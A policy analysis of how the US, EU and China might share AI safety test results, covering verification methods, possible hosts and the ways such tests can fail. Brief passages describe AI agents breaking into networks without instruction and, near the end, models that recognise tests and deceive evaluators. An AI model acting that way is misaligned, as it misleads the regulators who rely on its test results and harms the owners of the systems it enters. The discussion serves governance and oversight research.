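The US standards body is the obvious choice for talks about testing, but its reports on Chinese models make its participation awkward for Beijing. Its nearest Chinese counterpart, CnAISDA, does no testing. The Chinese officials most likely to attend have little control over the officials whose decisions matter. An AI warning could reach Xi through Cai Qi, who runs Xi's office and sits on the party commission above the CAC, though Cai may never meet an American negotiator.

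Asia Society expects the talks to take at least one to two years and to produce several loosely connected arrangements, with technical contacts under political supervision. That seems realistic, but it may put too much weight on organisation. Better institutions would let Washington and Beijing carry out a decision to share test methods, but would not give them a reason to make that decision. The FDA, for example, had the expertise and authority but still declined for years to rely on European inspectors.

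### What the two countries' documents have in common

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic search for topics the two sides could discuss. In April 2024, the team collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards, company white papers and reports accompanying new models. Researchers read them line by line in the original languages and labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method they dealt with. Two authors then independently graded the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled their disagreements by discussion.

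The paper found more agreement about dangers than about remedies. Overlap was strong on unreliable systems and on the need to tell users how a system works, and at least moderate on every other risk except privacy. Among the remedies, overlap was strong only on using AI to improve safety and on bringing companies, academics and officials together. It was weak on liability, disclosure and formal risk assessments.

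The American and Chinese documents showed moderate agreement on evaluation. Both countries wanted standardised tests before and after release, but they disagreed about what to test. American documents focused mainly on whether models could help with weapons and hacking, while a Chinese benchmark put hazardous chemicals under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. The Americans valued outside auditors for their independence, whereas the Chinese documents mostly treated them as an option for companies that could not do the testing themselves.

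Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the governments discuss tests for dangerous abilities and ways to keep advanced models from terrorists and other non-state actors. They would leave reliability, robustness and other ordinary product safety questions to standards bodies and keep them separate from national security. Unofficial meetings of scientists and lawyers could discuss newer ideas, such as compute thresholds.

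The study is already dated, because much of its American material came from Biden's executive order, which Trump has since revoked. The study notes this, and also that documents may not reflect practice. Its Chinese and American sources also differ. Companies produced 115 of the 241 Chinese passages but only 22 of the 189 American ones, and 161 of the American passages came from the executive branch. Some of the overlap may therefore show that Chinese companies agreed with the Biden administration, which is weaker evidence of what the Chinese state would accept from Trump.

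Later events have partly supported the study. Bessent's list of dangers in September included non-state actors, as the study had proposed. But it also included uncontrollable agents, and in 2024 the study had found only some evidence of Chinese concern about AI escaping human control. Two years later, Xi was raising the issue of human control at summits.

### Are the talks worth having?

Sceptics can point out that ten weeks after the Washington summit, neither government had named a contact for the incident channel or published a definition of an incident. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar, argues that Beijing's aim is "to keep dragging things out and keep talking", and Beijing has given up very little at three summits (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*). Vague promises can also do harm, because a government that believes it has a working hotline may take an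 unanswered call during an intrusion as an admission of guilt.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks any arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". But he sees an opening because Trump's confidence that America is ahead makes Trump more willing to approve talks. Cui Fan, a Chinese economist, similarly says the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). Beijing is unlikely to accept that arrangement permanently.

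Advocates answer that countries can cooperate to prevent accidents without first settling their rivalry. Siddiqui and colleagues recall that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on preventing unintended nuclear detonations during the Cold War. In CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), analysts said the September summit's modest steps mattered because working groups can keep disputes from escalating. An incident channel also doesn't require either side to reveal its tests, change its laws or trust the other's regulators.

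The advocates have the better case on the channel, because AI agents have already broken into other people's systems without being told to, and a practice call between two named officials would take very little effort. The sceptics are right so far about evaluation. One sentence in a speech by the American treasury secretary is weak evidence that shared tests will follow, let alone recognition. A session of the AI Dialogue attended by people who test models would be better evidence.

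### Where this leaves the EU

The EU is not part of the talks. The September texts are bilateral, and Trump has suggested that no other country comes close to the United States and China in AI. The EU is a member of the G20, so its leaders will be in Miami, but they will not be in the meeting between Trump and Xi.

Europe is exposed to the same accidents. Washington and Beijing could exchange warnings without telling Germany if an American AI agent entered a Chinese network through servers in Frankfurt. The AI Office might learn of this from the developer, if the intrusion counted as a serious incident under the AI Act, or from the CAC, if the AI Office and the CAC had a confidentiality arrangement.

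The EU has better access to American testing methods than China does, because the AI Office and the US standards body work together in the international network. If the United States began an exchange with China using the network's public guidance, Chinese practice would also move closer to Europe's. If the two countries instead developed private methods for testing the most dangerous abilities, the AI Office might have to judge American and Chinese models without knowing how either government had tested them.

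## Proposals and forums for shared evaluation, 2025 to 2026

By early December 2026 the United States, the European Union and China had no agreement on sharing evaluation evidence, but researchers had proposed several ways to do it. The simplest proposal was for developers to write one document for several regulators. The most ambitious would let rival governments check claims about a model without having to trust each other or the developer.

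### One safety report for several regulators

The EU and some American states already ask AI developers for similar documents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. The EU's Code of Practice also calls for a framework and a model report. A developer could write one set of documents and add what each regulator needs.

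The two regimes still differ in scope and timing. California's compute threshold is ten times the European one. Californian reports are public, while European model reports go to the AI Office. California usually gives a company 15 days to report a serious incident, while the EU's Code gives it two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. A company could meet the shorter deadline in both places only if the regulators agreed on what counts as an incident.

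California's law also allows a limited form of equivalence, in which the state's emergency services office can accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is about as strict or stricter. Accepting European rules in the same way would require a change in the law but no treaty. Common reports would not make test results comparable, because each company would still choose its own tests. They would also do little for coordination with China, where the CAC asks for keyword lists and question banks rather than a framework for catastrophic risk.

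A safety case goes further than a report because the developer must explain why the evidence supports the conclusion. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* breaks each case into claims, arguments and evidence. For example, the claim might be that a novice cannot use the model to break into a company's network. The argument might be that the model fails at the necessary steps even without safeguards, and the evidence would be the model's scores on hacking tests. The developer could add a module on harmful manipulation for Europe and one on content for China.

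The paper proposes three tools: a builder that updates the case when new results arrive, a validator that regulators or accredited outsiders use to check it, and a registry of approved versions. The three governments are unlikely to share a registry, but they could share a file format. They might still disagree about the arguments. For example, a developer may argue that its model is no more dangerous than one already on sale, but a regulator who never approved the older model has little reason to accept that.

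### The Oxford proposals for Brussels and London

*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from Oxford's AI governance group, proposes four ways for the EU's AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute to divide their work.

| Level | Meaning | Examples in evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Both teams work on one problem together | Test released models jointly; recognise each other's results |
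| Coordination | Each adapts its work to the other's | Agree who evaluates which systems; accredit test developers in the same way |
| Communication | Each informs the other but need not change anything | Share testing tools and interpretations |
| Separation | Each works alone | Run tests that need sensitive information or deep access to a model |

The brief recommends collaborating on less sensitive subjects, especially problems that neither side can solve alone, and working separately on the most sensitive tests. Those include many of the tests that governments most want to run before a model's release. Mutual recognition would therefore begin with the less dangerous subjects, much as it did under Common Criteria.

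Thurnherr and colleagues also see a use for duplication when a method is uncertain, since two institutes can interpret the same results separately and learn from any disagreement. This exception is sensible because saving staff time does little good if both institutes adopt the same mistake.

When the brief appeared in March 2025, the British institute had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office had evaluated none. The AI Office has since gained testing experience and the power to fine companies, which may object if the AI Office obtains the results of tests they took voluntarily in Britain.

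The brief offers its four levels as a model for other pairs of institutes. Coordination on methods looks feasible between the United States and the European Union, but recognition does not yet. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) favours "AI safety in parallel", which it calls modest and pragmatic. In the Oxford scheme, this would probably be separation with some communication.

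### Turning a policy goal into a claim that others can check

Rivals need verification, which means checking a commitment or a factual claim about a model without relying on the word of whoever makes it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by the Safe AI Forum, examines how the United States and China might do this. Its 12 authors include Chinese and Western researchers. The paper turns governance goals into concrete claims, then discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

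Take the goal that companies should not release models that make serious cyberattacks easy. Nobody can check that as it stands, but it could become three narrower claims:

1. The model with a certain digital fingerprint solved fewer than 20 of 100 agreed hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each and its safeguards off.
2. The company's public service runs the model with that fingerprint.
3. The company does not offer a stronger, untested model anywhere else.

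The fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters calculated from the model's weights. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so it identifies the exact version of the model. The third claim is the hardest to check because it concerns something that should not exist.

**Oversight-based verification** relies on people, such as inspectors who could watch the hacking test, read the company's logs and interview its staff. The United Nations advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also recommends protecting whistleblowers, so that employees can credibly confirm or contradict their employer's claims. Oversight is the most mature of the three approaches, since auditors and safety inspectors already work this way in many industries.

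An inspector with enough access to check a company's claims may also be able to copy its technology. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's officials into its leading laboratories. Each could inspect its own companies and send the other a report, but the recipient would have to trust the inspectors. China would also need new arrangements for outside evaluators. The technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, published in The Indian Express, that Chinese regulators can examine training data and algorithms, but that the rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory.

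**Proof-based verification** replaces some of that trust with mathematics. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes methods by which one party runs an agreed program on private data and proves the result to another without revealing the data. For the first claim, the laboratory would publish the fingerprint h and then prove that it holds weights w for which:

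hash(w) = h and score(T, w) = s

Here T is the hacking test and s is the reported score. The other government would learn h and s but not the weights. Lawfare cites a pilot by the non-profit OpenMined, the British institute and Anthropic, so the general approach has been tried. A full mathematical proof for a frontier model would still take far more computing power than the test itself.

Sampling takes less computation than a full proof. The laboratory could publish a fingerprint of its 1,000 recorded answers, so that it cannot change them later, and the inspector could pick some at random and have the model generate them again under the same settings. If the laboratory falsified 5% of the answers, n checks would expose at least one of them with a probability of about 1 − 0.95^n, which reaches 95% at 59 checks. The method works only where both sides trust the repeat run, and neither sampling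 nor a full proof shows that the hacking tasks were good tests.

**Infrastructure-based verification** examines the chips and data centres. It suits the second and third claims, because a hidden model still needs hardware to run on. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) concerns records of the data that enter and leave a group of AI chips. As the title indicates, the method is meant to work without a processor that both sides trust, since neither Beijing nor Washington is likely to rely on records produced by the other's chips. Other proposals would build security features into the chips or put tamper-proof enclosures around them.

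This approach is the least mature, as engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) nevertheless finds that governments could verify some agreements with existing hardware, though others would need major investment.

Finding secret data centres is a further problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) uses an estimate that a government could detect a facility with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but notes that the figure rests on a single analysis and that hardly anyone has studied active concealment. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 of them could train a model with 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days. A facility half that size, which might escape notice, would need about two months. Being able to detect facilities of 10,000 chips would therefore not be enough to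 enforce a limit near the European threshold.

Shih and colleagues also draw on earlier cooperation between countries. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspections are the usual precedents, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers their lessons. The International Atomic Energy Agency combines records of nuclear material with site visits, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images, so a state trying to cheat has to defeat several methods at once. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a site cover sensitive equipment during some inspections, under rules the parties agreed in advance. AI inspectors could adopt both practices.

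The comparison has limits because model weights, unlike uranium, can be copied. The paper notes that the weights of frontier models can run to terabytes, which makes theft somewhat easier to notice. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may become obstacles before the technical limits do. It does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Shih and colleagues want research on verification tools that both countries can trust, which would probably require engineers from both to examine the designs.

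### What the World Internet Conference study measured

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assesses how well prepared 24 countries are to manage frontier AI risks. For each country, researchers looked for public evidence of 130 facts, such as whether a safety institute exists. They grouped the facts under 22 indicators and six dimensions and gave each indicator a tier from S, the highest, to D. The evidence runs to 31 August 2026. The United States and China are among the 24, but the EU is represented only by France, Germany and Italy.

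| Dimension | Assessments in tier S or A |
|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% |
| Risk monitoring, early warning and response | 44% |
| Coordinated governance and capacity building | 41% |
| Verification and compliance | 36% |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% |

Mutual recognition of certification falls in the lowest-scoring dimension, where it shares an indicator with dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement. Fewer than 30% of the countries reached tier S or A on this indicator, and the other published shares imply that the number was seven. But those seven do not necessarily recognise anyone's AI tests. The indicator uses six facts:

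- the national accreditor has signed an international recognition arrangement;
- the country has an agreement with another on regulating AI;
- someone accepts cross-border complaints about AI;
- the country has investigated AI, or shared information about it, with another country since 2024;
- a court or authority has ruled on a foreign AI provider since 2024;
- foreign AI services face a compliance review or other conditions for entering the market.

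Tier S requires all six facts. Tier A requires the joint work, the ruling and either the complaints procedure or the market review. A country would therefore reach tier A without accepting any foreign certificates if it had exchanged information about a chatbot with a neighbour, fined the chatbot's foreign developer and reviewed foreign services before they opened. Of the six facts, only the first concerns recognition, and it covers accreditation in general. The indicator reflects a country's power over foreign companies more than its willingness to rely on foreign testers.

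The results for related subjects are easier to interpret. Fourteen countries had stable arrangements for participating in international bodies and standards work, but only seven had them for warning each other about risks and holding joint exercises, and six for reporting incidents. Governments evidently find it easier to take part in international bodies than to share information about risks and incidents.

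The study proposes that governments first exchange methods and test models jointly, and then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". Governments would agree on risk categories, test conditions and how to present the results. Reports would separate what a model can do from the risk that remains once its safeguards are on, and testers would review the findings after each major update. Checks on companies' promises would start with reading records, then move to testing the model, and then to technical methods such as privacy-preserving audits. The work could begin with small pilots. The study sets no timetable and does not specify which authority would accept whose results.

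According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the Cyberspace Administration organises the conference, which is China's most prominent forum on cyberspace governance. The study therefore comes from an event run by one of the regulators its proposals concern. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge was one of the study's two leaders, and British and French organisations contributed, but everyone in the writing group worked for a Chinese institution or the conference itself. Ó hÉigeartaigh also helped write the paper by Shih and colleagues, so the two November publications are not fully independent support for the same ideas.

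Relying on public documents also puts secretive programmes at a disadvantage. A classified American test could earn credit only if officials had published something about it, and the study cautions that an arrangement may exist even if no public document describes it. The study does not represent any country's position, so its support for eventual recognition is encouraging but weak evidence of what the CAC would accept.

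### Who could host shared evaluation

None of the bodies that might host this work can test frontier models itself, and most were not set up to.

| Possible host | Members | Mandate | Testing ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding signatories | Promote beneficial, safe and fair AI | None known |
| UN scientific panel | Independent experts | Assess evidence on AI | None; reviews existing research |
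| UN Global Dialogue | Open to all UN member states | Discuss AI governance | None |
| ISO/IEC | National standards bodies worldwide | Write voluntary standards | None; laboratories can test against its standards |
| CEN-CENELEC | National standards bodies in Europe | Write European standards, some with legal effect | None; laboratories can test against its standards |
| Manchester Compact | Not settled; Britain plans to seek it through the G20 | Human oversight, disclosure and independent checks | Not settled |

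China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. It is the newest of the intergovernmental bodies and might be able to borrow testers from Chinese institutes. But the United States is very unlikely to send evidence about American models to an organisation that China initiated, and the EU has shown no sign of wanting to use it for evaluation.

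The two UN bodies have a better claim to represent the world. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The panel could compare published tests and explain why their results differ, but neither body can require a developer to hand over a model. China wants AI rules made under the UN, and the EU generally supports multilateral work, but President Trump rejects global regulation.

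Standards bodies are the most promising place to settle evaluation methods. ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, have a joint committee on AI in which American, Chinese and European national bodies all take part. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University, objects to standards made in the United States and prefers tests that third parties can repeat. A shared standard could address that objection, and Beijing might accept it where it would not accept an American one.

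An ISO/IEC standard can also gain legal status under the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, can adopt it as a European standard, which the EU can then recognise as a harmonised standard. The United States and China have no vote in CEN-CENELEC, but they could influence the text at the ISO/IEC stage.

The main weakness of the proposals by Faveri and colleagues is their slow pace. Their five-phase plan for standards bodies makes certification the link between different regimes in the third phase. Their separate plan for governments puts cross-border integration three to five years after the start. At that pace, a standard could usefully cover how to design and report a test, but not the test questions.

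Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact on 30 November 2026, and Britain will pursue it during its G20 presidency in 2027. The United States, China and the EU all belong to the G20, and Britain has the strongest public testing institute of any likely host. The proposal includes independent checks, but Burnham has not explained who would carry them out. The United States, China and the EU have not committed to the compact, and American opposition to global rules could reduce it to a statement of principles.

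The bilateral US–China dialogue is a poor substitute, since experts who spoke to VOA expect it to deal with incident notices rather than AI governance as a whole. The most likely division of labour over the next few years is that the network of AI institutes runs joint tests, ISO/IEC standardises the methods, and pairs of governments negotiate any recognition.

### One test file and three authorities

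An example shows how much work a shared file could save. An American laboratory wants to offer a new model to the public in the United States, Europe and mainland China. (The Chinese part is hypothetical for the leading American developers, which do not serve the mainland.) An independent American company runs four tests and records the model's fingerprint, the settings and the transcripts:

1. **Hacking.** The model attempts 100 tasks ten times each with its safeguards off, and solves 60 at least once.
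2. **Biology.** It answers 200 secret questions about dangerous pathogens, also without safeguards, and gets 140 right.
3. **Safeguards.** It receives 1,000 dangerous requests in English, half of them jailbreaks, and refuses 960.
4. **Content.** It answers 1,000 questions in Chinese, sampled from a bank of 2,000 that follows the Chinese standard. Reviewers accept 930 answers.

The laboratory gives the same file to the US standards body, the AI Office and the CAC. Under the current rules, they could probably use it as follows.

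| Test | US standards body | AI Office | CAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Reuse in part. The office would add private tasks that the model cannot have seen in training. | Reuse, after checking some transcripts. | Not needed. The Chinese standard has no such test. |
| Biology | Repeat the most sensitive part in a classified setting. | Reuse if a European expert can inspect the questions. Otherwise repeat. | Not needed. The laboratory should leave it out. |
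| Safeguards | Reuse. The requests cover weapons and hacking, and the office works in English. | Reuse in part. Repeat in other European languages and on the version going on sale. | Repeat in Chinese, with the required questions. |
| Content | Not needed for its main work on national security. | Mostly not needed. Answers about discrimination may be useful. | Reuse as the company's self-assessment. Officials still question the model. |

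The AI Office could avoid one full test, or two if it can see the biology questions, and the American office could avoid one. The content test saves the laboratory no work, because only the CAC needs it and the laboratory would have to do it anyway. The laboratory would also need to add to the file evidence on harmful manipulation and loss of control, which European officials would want, and checks on samples of the training data, which a Chinese assessor would want.

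The same score can also have different consequences in each jurisdiction. If a model solved 60 hacking tasks, the result would trigger no automatic response in the United States, though it might lead to more government testing. In the European Union, the score would matter if the developer's own framework required stronger safeguards above 50 tasks. In China, it would not affect the filing.

The file can also go out of date during the Chinese procedure. If CAC officials dislike some answers, the laboratory will retrain the model and submit it again. The new version has a different fingerprint, so the hacking and biology results no longer apply to it exactly. The simplest solution is a separate Chinese version, but then the three authorities would no longer be judging the same model.

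China's needs may move closer to those of the United States and the European Union. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the CAC has recently demanded safety tests and protection against loss of control. They add that, unlike the United States, China has no central body for testing AI, so if the CAC started asking for the hacking results, it would still need someone to interpret them.

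### Weak testers, leaks and models that recognise a test

Mutual recognition of test results could lead developers to choose the weakest tester. If a model had a dangerous ability that two testers would each detect 90% of the time and a third only 60%, three independent tests would all miss it with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.4%. If every authority accepted any one result and the developer chose the third tester, that probability would rise to 40%. The 0.4% figure overstates the benefit of duplicate testing because testers often share blind spots, but developers would still have a strong incentive to pick a lenient tester.

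Random retests would help only slowly. If one of the better testers rechecked a fifth of the models that the weak one had passed, the chance of catching a mistake would be 7.2% for each dangerous model (0.4 × 0.2 × 0.9). After ten dangerous models, the chance of catching the weak tester at least once would be only about 53%. A faster method is to give every tester a model with a known hidden ability and see who finds it. The authorities themselves should also assign the testers, which fits the Oxford proposal for clear rules on who evaluates what.

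Leaks are harder to prevent, because some findings could serve as instructions for causing harm. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers verification and shared protocols suitable for cooperation, but warns that working together can expose sensitive information and advance dangerous capabilities. Dividing the file into modules reduces this risk because each authority receives only what it needs. In the example, the CAC would not receive the biology questions or the hacking transcripts. Proof-based methods are not yet ready for frontier models, so a government that sees only a score must still trust whoever produced it.

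Chinese and Western experts share a third worry, that a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. According to The Indian Express, version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework lists models that deceive evaluators as a risk. The paper *Position* (2026) argues that behavioural tests cannot verify the safety claims governments now require. It draws this conclusion from seven main cases from regimes in Europe, the United States, Asia and elsewhere, and proposes using evidence about a model's internal workings as well.

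If a model deceives one tester, recognition of the test result could spread the mistake to three governments. Verification would not catch it, because a mathematical proof can show what answer a model gave in a test but not how it will answer customers. Access to the model's internals may reveal whether it detected the test, so an authority that relies on a foreign result should ask what access the tester had. The authority should also monitor the model after release. Dong suggests tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Investigators in any of the three jurisdictions could compare these records with the original test.
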